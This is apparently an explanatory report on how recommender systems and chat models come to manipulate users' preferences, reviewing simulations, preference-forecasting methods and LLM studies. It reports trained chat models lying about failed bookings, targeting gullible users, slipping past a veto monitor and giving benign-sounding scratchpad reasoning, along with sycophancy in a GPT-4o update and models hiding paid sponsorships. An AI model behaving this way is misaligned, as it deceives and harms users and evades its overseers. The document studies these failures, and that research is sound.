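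The simulation includes a polarising effect, loosely based on studies of social media users who encountered opposing views. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on later left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users. No probability can rise above 0.75.

Suppose each opposing article raises the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by exactly 10%. A program that showed the strong left user only left-wing articles would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it first showed seven right-wing articles, those would get only 0.7 clicks on average, but they would raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles to the limit of 0.75. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of about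 18.

Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a Q-learning program in this environment with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which gives future rewards almost full weight. They used basic Q-learning instead of the neural-network version common in industry because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. They then ran the trained program 10,000 times with each user.

With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of each run on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The same pattern appeared with four users it had not seen in training, including an "extremely left" user who started at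 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the others.

The results for the centrist user support the view that the program showed other users unpopular articles because this changed their tastes. The polarising effect doesn't apply to centrists, and the program mostly showed this user the centrist articles they already preferred. It therefore showed unpopular articles mainly to users whose tastes they would change. The paper's definition of exploiting user tampering implies a more direct test, which is to retrain the program with the polarising effect switched off and see whether its recommendations change.

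A simple rule recommended articles at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with the source that had earned the most clicks. It earned about as much as the trained program. Evans and Kasirzadeh consider this a further cause for concern, since retraining repeatedly led to the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one earned similar rewards. But the rule's random phase also showed users some opposing articles and so polarised them by accident. Its score therefore does not show how much a recommender could earn without changing its users, which is needed to calculate the incentive in this case.

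### How the simulated users determine the result

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a different result in a simulation that used the neural-network version of Q-learning and a more detailed model of political belief. Each user has a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the program chooses among seven categories of article from far left to far right. Articles near a user's position pull the user towards them, and distant articles push the user away. Users who see too many articles they dislike leave the service.

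The simulation compared five recommenders on the same 1,000 users. One chose at random, and another followed a fixed rule that first sampled categories and then repeated the most clicked one. The other three learned from experience. One of these was rewarded for all clicks, one only for clicks on extreme articles, and one only for clicks on moderate articles.

| Recommender | Click rate | Share of users who left | Effect on beliefs |
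|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% | Little change |
| Fixed rule | 61% | 20% | Users gathered in seven narrow ranges |
| Rewarded for all clicks | 60% | 15% | Small average shift, with peaks near −0.5 and 0.25 |
| Rewarded for extreme clicks | 59% | 18% | Users moved to about −0.8 or 0.8 |
| Rewarded for moderate clicks | 51% | 23% | Users moved to the moderate range |

The recommender rewarded for extreme clicks learned to show moderately left-wing users moderately left-wing articles first, then far-left articles once they were engaged with the service, because engaged users changed their beliefs more readily. It also sometimes showed far-left articles to moderately right-wing users, which pushed them further right.

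The recommender rewarded for all clicks had little to gain from such a strategy. In this model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user, and the service always has articles near every position, so a user with extreme views brings few additional clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh's program also learned by trial and error to collect clicks over many steps, but in their simulation polarisation could raise a user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.75. Neither simulation tests which model is closer to real people.

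The recommender that moved users to the political extremes had a click rate only one percentage point below that of the recommender rewarded for all clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* treats the lower click rate and greater loss of users as strong arguments against deploying a system like the first. But an outside observer who saw only the click rates would have poor evidence that one system had transformed people's beliefs while the other had left them roughly where they were.

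### Product testing as an outer loop

In principle, a company's product team could play the same role as population-based training, because teams commonly give two versions of a recommender to separate groups of users and keep the version with better results. In the ten-round example, any test lasting at least two rounds would favour the version that changes its users' tastes by starting with B, even if nobody on the team wanted this result.

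The claim that ordinary product testing has this effect on real platforms is an inference. In 2023 Carroll and colleagues suggested only that it might. They noted that platforms were considering longer-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, and that this change could allow slower manipulation that is harder to detect. They also pointed out that companies have had to deliberately lower the ranking of angry and sensational posts. This is consistent with recommenders having learned to exploit such posts for immediate engagement, though they acknowledged that supply and demand may explain part of the posts' spread.

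There is now direct evidence that an automated outer loop operates on a major platform. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe a system at YouTube in which large language models propose, train and test changes to the recommender. One agent generates candidates and scores them on stored data. Another decides which of them deserve a live experiment and ranks them by business measures that take days or weeks to arrive. Wang and colleagues report several successful launches. They express the problem as

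maximise *M*(θ(Φ)) over Φ, subject to *G*(Φ) ≤ *C*

where Φ is a configuration of the recommender, θ(Φ) is the model that training produces from it, *M* stands for the business measures in live use, and *G*(Φ) ≤ *C* limits costs such as computing time. Training each model is the inner loop and choosing Φ is the outer loop. *RecHarness* (2026), which concerns a similar automated system, uses the term "outer loop" for the stage with live measures and lists three other projects that develop recommenders in a closed loop with language models.

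The configuration includes the definition of the reward on which the recommender trains, so the outer loop can change what the inner loop optimises. Population-based training did not do this in the unit tests. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, and the agents' instructions also limit how much certain other measures may change. But a new reward definition could raise *M* either by serving people's tastes better or by changing them.

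None of this shows that the YouTube system has found such a definition. Its selection is also weaker in some respects than selection in the unit tests. Krueger and colleagues saw the most failures with large populations and frequent selection, whereas live experiments are slow and expensive. *RecHarness* describes such automated trials as costly and noisy, with low success rates when a language model chooses freely what to try. The YouTube agents also pass on configurations, from which the system trains new models, so a behavior that one model learned by chance would not spread as directly as under population-based training. Although the outer loop is documented, its effect on users' preferences is still a conjecture.

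### What a pass proves

A failed unit test shows that a training process can reveal an incentive to shift its inputs, at least in a simple setting. A pass shows much less, because it applies only to the algorithm with the settings tested. Q-learning would have passed every time if Krueger and colleagues had used ordinary starting conditions, and population-based training did better with small populations. A company that later doubles the number of candidates it compares would therefore need to repeat the test.

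An algorithm that sometimes fails can also pass a test by chance. If it fails in a third of runs, as Q-learning did, five runs will include no failures about 13% of the time. If it fails in a tenth of runs, even 30 runs will include none about 4% of the time.

The results with context swapping are the strongest reason not to assume that an algorithm that passes the unit tests will behave well elsewhere. Context swapping brought algorithms close to a perfect result in those tests, but failed to limit the drift in a news simulation that was itself very crude. Krueger and colleagues argue that failing a unit test is a warning about an algorithm's behaviour elsewhere, and their results with population-based training fit that claim.

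Of the quantities needed for assurance, a unit test can measure only the revealed incentive, and only if the tester runs the company's selection process as well as its training code. An automated selection process such as YouTube's might be easier to test than one carried out by a team of engineers, because its owner could connect the same software to simulated users whose tastes respond to recommendations. A unit test can't measure how much a platform would gain by changing its real users' preferences, because the test's designer sets that gain. It also can't measure how far real preferences move or whether people would approve.

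No one appears to have published a case of applying these unit tests to a production recommender. The later experiments by Farquhar and his co-authors and by Evans and Kasirzadeh also used artificial users. Access is one obstacle. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that even Twitter, which had published parts of its recommendation code, had not released the trained weights outsiders would need to examine the model for manipulation. But a unit test of a learning algorithm requires neither trained weights nor data about users. A company could run one privately with its own training and selection software, as could an auditor with access to that software.

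## Forecasting how a recommender would shift its users

In the artificial environments of the previous section, a programmer decided how users respond to what they see. To forecast how a new recommender would change a platform's real users, an assessor needs a rule that describes how those users respond. Some researchers write the rule by hand, and others fit it to records of what people saw and chose. More recently, some have used language models to simulate the users. With an accurate forecast, a company would know how large a shift to expect, relative to a chosen baseline, before anyone used the new system.

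### How preferences drift without an incentive

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. If *p*<sub>t</sub> stands for a user's preferences at step *t* and *q*<sub>t</sub> for the item the platform shows, the user's affinity for the item is again a dot product, *p*<sub>t</sub>ᵀ*q*<sub>t</sub>, which here lies between −1 and 1. After the user sees the item, their preferences become

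*p*<sub>t+1</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>t</sub> + η(*p*<sub>t</sub>ᵀ*q*<sub>t</sub>)*q*<sub>t</sub>

where η measures how impressionable the user is, and the sign ∝ means that the model rescales the result to a fixed length.

Suppose a platform shows everyone the same item at every step, and η is 0.1. A user who starts with an affinity of 0.5 reaches 0.54 after one step, 0.83 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. A user who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.97 after twenty steps. The platform drives its users to opposite extremes even though it has no incentives, since it maximises no score and learns nothing.

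If a platform personalises recommendations by repeatedly showing each user the item closest to their tastes, everyone near that item converges on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Keeping preferences where they started is harder, because even the closest item shifts the user's preferences towards it. Dean and Morgenstern show that a random mix of items, with carefully chosen probabilities, can hold preferences roughly in place if the catalogue is varied enough and users become less impressionable over time. The platform must also know the user's initial preferences, but each item it shows to learn those preferences changes them a little.

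*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule, in which a click raises the user's interest in an item by a fixed amount and not clicking lowers it by the same amount. The interest of a user who is more likely than not to click therefore tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely still. The paper compares five recommenders over 5,000 simulated steps. Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew which items would gain most from each click and always showed those. In this model, that strategy also maximises long-run engagement. A recommender that knew only the user's current interests came second, followed by two standard learning algorithms. Interests still drifted under random recommendations, but more slowly than under the other four.

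Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, add a platform that keeps updating its estimate of the user's preferences. In their model, if the platform estimates a 62% chance that a moderately impressionable user will like an item, the true chance is about 79%. The platform raises its estimate to match, and the user's preference rises above it again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the estimate and the preference never settle, unlike the click forecasts in the earlier retraining example, which stopped at 75%.

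They also ran simulations that started from real ratings of films and songs. The predicted chance of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1. But the ratings supplied only the starting point, and the drift came from the rule.

A three-week experiment at Facebook provides evidence about real people but not about the rule. Kalimeris and colleagues identified users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of these users, the researchers cut the ranking score of such videos by 90%. This group saw progressively fewer of the videos than a control group of the same size, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's taste had changed.

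The model of Kalimeris and colleagues also has an odd causal structure, because the user's true preferences depend directly on the platform's estimate of them. Changing that estimate in the platform's database would change the user's preferences even if the user saw nothing new. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) raises this objection to a model of the same kind. It recommends testing such models on data from deployed recommenders, but does not do so. Later, *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) looks for policies that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content. Its test also uses real film data only to initialise a simulation.

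### Learning the rule from records

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed learning how preferences change from data that platforms already hold, namely the lists of items each user saw and the item the user chose from each list. Preferences do not appear in these records, so the method begins with an assumption about how people choose. The probability that a user with preferences *u* picks item *x* is proportional to

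(share of *x* in the list) × exp(β *x*ᵀ*u*)

where β measures how consistently the user picks what they prefer. If two items have equal shares of the list and their values to the user differ by 0.5, the user picks the better one 62% of the time when β is 1, and 88% of the time when β is 4.

A neural network then reads a user's past lists and choices and outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have at the next step. The choice model converts these into predicted choices:

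P(next choice) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> P(next choice | *u*, next list) × P(*u* | history)

Training adjusts the network until the choices that users actually made become likely under this formula. The network never receives anyone's true preferences.

To forecast how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, the assessor lets it select a list for a simulated user. The network and the choice model generate a choice, which the assessor adds to the user's history before repeating the process. The forecast is the average of many such runs.

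This forecast starts from users whose preferences earlier recommenders may already have changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained more networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These predictions were somewhat less accurate, probably in part because a person's initial preferences do not capture everything about their initial state that affects their later preferences.

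### Safe shifts

A forecast says how preferences would move, and an assessor still needs something to compare it with. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as changes that designers are willing to trust, and flag recommenders whose effects differ greatly from them. For a recommender π, they measure the difference as

*D* = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[(*x*<sub>t</sub>)ᵀ*u*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup> − (*x*<sub>t</sub>)ᵀ*u*<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup>]

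where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the item the user chooses under π, *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup> is their preferences at that point, and *u*<sub>t</sub><sup>safe</sup> is what their preferences would have been after a safe shift. The formula asks how much less the user's choices would be worth to the person they would otherwise have become.

In the ten-round example, if the original taste is the safe one, *D* is 2.7, which is the program's whole gain from the change in taste. Subtracting the 0.2 lost in the first round leaves the present incentive of 2.5. An accurate forecast could therefore help an assessor calculate the incentive as well as the shift.

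The measure captures only changes that affect the value of the chosen items. If a music service made its users distrust newspapers, *D* would stay at zero as long as they only chose songs. Gains and losses can also cancel, so a total of zero does not prove that preferences stayed the same.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first, which they call very crude, is the user's initial preferences. The second is "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes a person would undergo with access to all content and the ability to process it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute the preferences that users would develop with a random recommender.

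The baselines can also guide training. The penalised objective at each step is

E[*r*(*u*<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup>) + ν<sub>1</sub>*r*(*u*<sub>0</sub>) + ν<sub>2</sub>*r*(*u*<sub>t</sub><sup>rnd</sup>)]

where *r* is the value of the chosen item according to the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and their preferences under a random recommender. The experiment gave all three terms equal weight. Two of them resemble path-specific objectives, because they value items by preferences that the system cannot alter. The first term still rewards engagement with preferences that the system has shaped, so the penalty weakens the incentive without removing it.

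### What the experiment found

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because only simulation let them compare the estimates with true preferences. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle, and most users started near 130°. The users expected future lists to resemble the current one, and tended to adopt preferences that would make such lists more enjoyable. Users with preferences near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose more consistently, which made them more valuable to a system that maximised engagement.

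The following scores are ten-step totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. Here the researchers used the users' true rules for both training and evaluation.

| Value of the chosen items according to | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Penalised myopic | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
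| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, 7.49, but the users' choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. Its distance from the initial-preference baseline was 7.57, so practically all of its engagement depended on the change in preferences. The myopic system had a distance of 3.72, even though it was trained to ignore later results.

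Adding the penalty reduced the engagement achieved by reinforcement learning by about 30% and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. The increase shows that training can optimise the new objective, but it is not independent evidence that users were better off, because the policy was trained to maximise that sum.

Penalised reinforcement learning also had a negative distance from the initial preferences, 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. The items its users chose would have suited their initial preferences better than the ones they had when choosing. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and they list the initial-preference baseline's tendency to encourage this as a shortcoming.

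Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, so the experiment gives no evidence of how often real recommenders do this.

### Errors in the learned forecast

To test whether the method would work without access to users' true rules, Carroll and colleagues trained their networks on simulated records. They used 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. They then used the learned model to evaluate policies and train new ones.

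| Policy | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

All four policies used reinforcement learning. The learned model correctly ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones, the comparison Carroll and colleagues emphasise. It reversed the order of the two penalised policies, though the difference between them was small.

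The estimates were much too favourable to the unpenalised policies. For the unpenalised policy trained on true users, the distance from the random baseline was 8.58, but the learned model's estimate was 3.53. A company using these estimates to choose between a penalised and an unpenalised system would still have chosen correctly. But if it had approved any recommender with an estimated sum of at least 7, it would have approved all four, including two whose true sums were below 7.

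Extrapolation may explain part of the error. In half of the logged trajectories, the recommender picked at random from selections that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time. Neither policy planned its selections to steer users over several steps, so the training data probably contained few histories like those that reinforcement learning creates. The random baseline was much easier to predict because half of the records came from a policy close to it, and the learned model reproduced well how preferences changed on average under random recommendations.

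A real platform might have the opposite problem, because its records would come mostly from systems that try to raise engagement and would rarely include a long series of random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues hope that platforms' records will cover many diverse policies. An assessor could check this by leaving out all records from one past recommender, training the model on the rest, and predicting what that recommender's users chose.

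### What choices cannot reveal

Such a check would test predicted choices, and a model can predict choices correctly while being wrong about preferences. A user who values one item 0.8 more than another and has a β of 1 will pick it 69% of the time from an evenly divided list, and so will a user who values it only 0.2 more but has a β of 4. If β changes over time, a user who becomes more decisive can look like one whose preference has grown stronger.

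Carroll and colleagues accept that several sets of beliefs about preferences may fit the same choices. They argue that some assumption about how preferences produce choices is almost unavoidable, because standard methods for learning this together with how preferences change require linear dynamics and a known number of hidden variables. In their experiment, a moderately wrong choice model did little harm. Larger errors worsened both the preference estimates and the predictions of choices, so a company could use its prediction error to improve the model. However, prediction error would not help it choose between two choice models that predict equally well.

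The simulated users also had to pick something from every list. Real users can close the app, and adding that option would require another assumption about what leaving reveals about their preferences. A company could avoid the choice model by forecasting only behaviour, but then it could not tell a new taste from a new habit.

### A random feed is not neutral

The random baseline removes the recommender's control over what each person sees, but a random feed still influences people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a random feed moved users towards 80°, while reinforcement learning drove them towards 270°. Jiang and colleagues found slow drift under random recommendations, and Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that uniformly random content can polarise a population under a rule like the one Dean and Morgenstern use.

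The effect of a random feed depends on the catalogue. If 60% of a platform's videos are about gaming, a random feed will show mostly gaming videos to someone who only wants to watch gardening. If this gradually made her a keen gamer, a recommender that left her love of gardening intact would appear to have caused a large shift, while the random feed, as the baseline, would have a distance of zero by definition.

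Carroll and colleagues use the initial preferences alongside the random baseline partly to hedge against such problems. They also warn that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders. It could also fail to penalise a harmful one if the list includes a shift that users would reject.

### Evidence from real records

Recent work uses real records to estimate how tastes vary with past behaviour, but has trouble isolating the recommender's contribution. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates how a user's preference for comedies depends on the share of comedies among their earlier choices. The estimated preference was high, with a narrow margin of error, at a share of 82/99, and moderately high but less certain at 49/99. This pattern could be because watching comedies creates a taste for them, or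 because people who always liked comedies chose more of them. The paper leaves preferences that change over time to future work.

*MEMOIR* (2026) models such change directly by dividing a user's history into periods, encoding each one with a language model, and using the direction of change to improve recommendations. Its most reliable gains were limited to some users. Knowing that a user's interest in cooking is rising can help a platform choose the next item, but an assessor also needs to know whether that interest would have risen without the platform.

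### Language models in the role of users

Language models are attractive for testing new recommenders because they can respond to items that a person never saw. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, created 5,000 simulated shoppers from Amazon purchase histories for office products and 20,000 from histories for toys and games. A language model wrote a profile of each shopper's interests and motives. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated shopper chose one item from a recommended list, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices. At intervals, the language model reread each shopper's history and revised the profile, keeping the original as an anchor.

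Yang and colleagues compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which produce each item's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. The generative recommenders generally kept each user's recommendations more varied and made different users' recommendations converge more slowly. These results describe what the shoppers were shown. The simulated preferences changed because the researchers instructed a language model to revise them, and the study's main measures do not show whether real shoppers would change in the same way or at the same speed.

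Researchers can also choose how fast a simulated user's interests drift. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field, describes doing this by adjusting how quickly the user's memory decays. This is useful for exploring possibilities, but a forecast needs a rate measured in real people. The survey also discusses whether a simulator matches real distributions and real causal responses. A simulator could reproduce the share of users who like cooking videos and still be wrong about how many would start to like them after seeing more.

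Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, tested a simulator in unusually varied ways. They built 1,000 simulated users from records of real people's behaviour and gave them daily schedules, moods and budgets. The simulated users then had to pick out films that their real counterparts had interacted with. When half of the films in a test were such films, the simulated users classified 82% of all the films correctly. When only a tenth were, they found 38% of the relevant ones. They also predicted film ratings more accurately than earlier simulators.

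Bougie and colleagues also had GPT-4o, another language model, judge whether the simulated users' reasoning and actions fitted their assigned personalities. It rated 84% of steps as consistent, compared with 29% for the best earlier simulator. But a simulated user can act consistently without changing as a real person would. Stronger evidence comes from live products. The simulator's estimates of engagement correlated with the results of past A/B tests, in which a platform gives different users different versions of a product, and recommender settings tuned in the simulator improved engagement with real people.

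Accurate forecasts of engagement do not guarantee accurate forecasts of preference shifts, however. In Carroll and colleagues' results, the learned model estimated engagement at 6.49 for the unpenalised policy trained on it, close to the true figure of 6.40. But it estimated that the chosen items would be worth 1.48 to users with the preferences they would have had under a random recommender, when the true value was −1.83.

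Other studies have found faults in the simulated users. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which one attribute is meant to control how long a user browses and others are meant to control what the user likes. The browsing attribute also affected the simulated preferences, which distorted evaluations based on user satisfaction. An assessor who made simulated users more active could therefore mistake a fault in the simulator for an effect of the recommender. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites a separate evaluation of how simulators select items, express preferences, request recommendations and give feedback, which found systematic differences from human behaviour. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) calls earlier attempts to reproduce filter bubbles with language-model users "limited in depth".

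A stricter validation would use a past experiment that randomly assigned people to two recommenders and later showed both groups the same list of items. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of the other then chose a cooking video. A simulator without access to these results should predict the ten-point difference. Because both groups chose from the same list, the difference could not be due to what the platform offered at that moment, though the test would still measure choices rather than preferences.

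## Tests of conversational language models

The simulated shoppers and film viewers in the last section were language models. Language models also run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which a company can train on the approval of the people who talk to them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the response.

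Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* why users' ratings appeal to developers. Users give ratings for free, while annotators must be paid. Satisfied users are also good for business, and their ratings can help a model adapt to each person's taste.

### How approval becomes an incentive

A user's approval, like a click on a recommendation, does not show whether the system served the user better or changed what the user wants. In the ten-round example, showing item B brought a benefit only in later rounds, so a program trained on one round at a time never showed it. A single chat reply, however, can both change a preference and satisfy the new one. For example, it can persuade a man who is trying to stay sober that he has earned a drink, then tell him to enjoy it. He rates the reply after reading it,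 so his rating already reflects the change. Training a chat model on one reply at a time therefore does not reliably hide the incentive to change users' preferences.

Language models also produce free text, so testers cannot try every possible reply on simulated users, as they could with every item in a recommender's catalogue given enough time. The same sentence may be sound advice in one conversation and manipulative in another.

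Users also describe themselves as they talk, and the model can adapt to what they say. Williams and colleagues contrast users with paid annotators, about whom a model usually has no information. A model trained on annotators' ratings can only learn to exploit them in ways that work on average, whereas a model trained on users' ratings can learn a different approach for each kind of user.

### Training on simulated approval

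Williams and colleagues tested whether training would lead a model to act on this incentive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations these users rated especially high or low, and repeated the cycle with the new model. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a thumbs up or down for each conversation, the kind of data companies get from real users. The conversations were one or two exchanges long and began from 128,000 opening situations in four environments.

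| Environment | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
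| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model already agreed too readily with users about politics and gave some bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme as training went on.

The action-advice environment comes closest to giving the model an incentive to change users' preferences. The simulated user begins undecided. If he chooses the harmful action, he enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gains by changing his choice. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In therapy talk and political questions, the model could earn its reward by agreeing with what the user already wanted or thought. In booking assistance, it earned its reward mostly by hiding a fact, but it sometimes tried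 to change the user's mind, for example by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. Gullible or dependent users approved when the model encouraged a harmful plan, and independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to recognise them from background details. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

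Average approval can hide an incentive to target susceptible users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 90% of them approve of encouragement, compared with 10% of everyone else. In both groups, 70% approve of sound advice. A model that advises everyone soundly scores 70%, and one that encourages everyone scores 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and advises the rest soundly scores 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4%. The incentive to target susceptible users exists, but a company comparing this model's average approval with that of the model that advises everyone soundly would see a difference of only 0.4 points.

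### Remedies and evaluations that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

In another experiment, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed harmful conversations before training. Each of the several versions of the veto helped in some environments, but none was clearly best. In booking assistance, the veto stopped the model being trained from lying about bookings, but that model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In therapy talk and political questions, the veto removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline examples that passed.

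Standard evaluations often missed the damage. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). Scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad behaviour. For the model that targeted 2% of users, the scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores without making the therapy-talk model much safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked.

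A language model used as a judge could recognise the open encouragement in therapy talk, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in booking assistance and action advice. A tester who uses a judge also needs prompts like the ones used to train the model being tested, and normally only the developer has them.

The models' written reasoning was also weak evidence of either good or bad intent. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A tester searching the scratchpad for hostile plans would have found mostly expressions of concern. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply.

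Like the unit tests, this work measures a revealed incentive but not its size among real users. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they trained on conversations of up to ten steps, harm did not increase significantly. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what models would learn from better long-horizon methods.

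Williams and colleagues cite one study from the same period that did involve people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Evidence from a product in use came the following spring.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The first account of the episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

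The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

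The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update. After two days of monitoring real use, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

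The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update used for training. A model that had learned to get undeserved approval would do well in both training and the test. The test also acted as an outer loop, since the company used it to decide which version to keep.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

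OpenAI at first blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could discourage flattery that pleases people at first and annoys them later. But optimizing over a longer period can also reward slower forms of influence that a sycophancy test might not detect.

The episode is good evidence that a real training process can move a deployed model towards seeking approval, and that ordinary checks can miss this. It is not evidence that users' preferences changed, because OpenAI reported on the model's behaviour, not on what users believed or wanted before and after.

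### Incentives given by instruction

A company can also make a chat model favour the company's interests through an instruction in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message. Such an instruction is not an incentive in the sense used so far, because no score has to reward the behaviour. An auditor with access to the system prompt can delete the instruction and see whether the behaviour stops. A tendency learned in training would remain after the deletion.

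*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt encouraged but did not require it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

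In a second test, the user asked for a particular unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Concealed the sponsorship when raising an alternative | Recommended the payday lender |
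|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

No model did best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lender but nearly always concealed the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so every model would have passed a test that checked only for factual errors.

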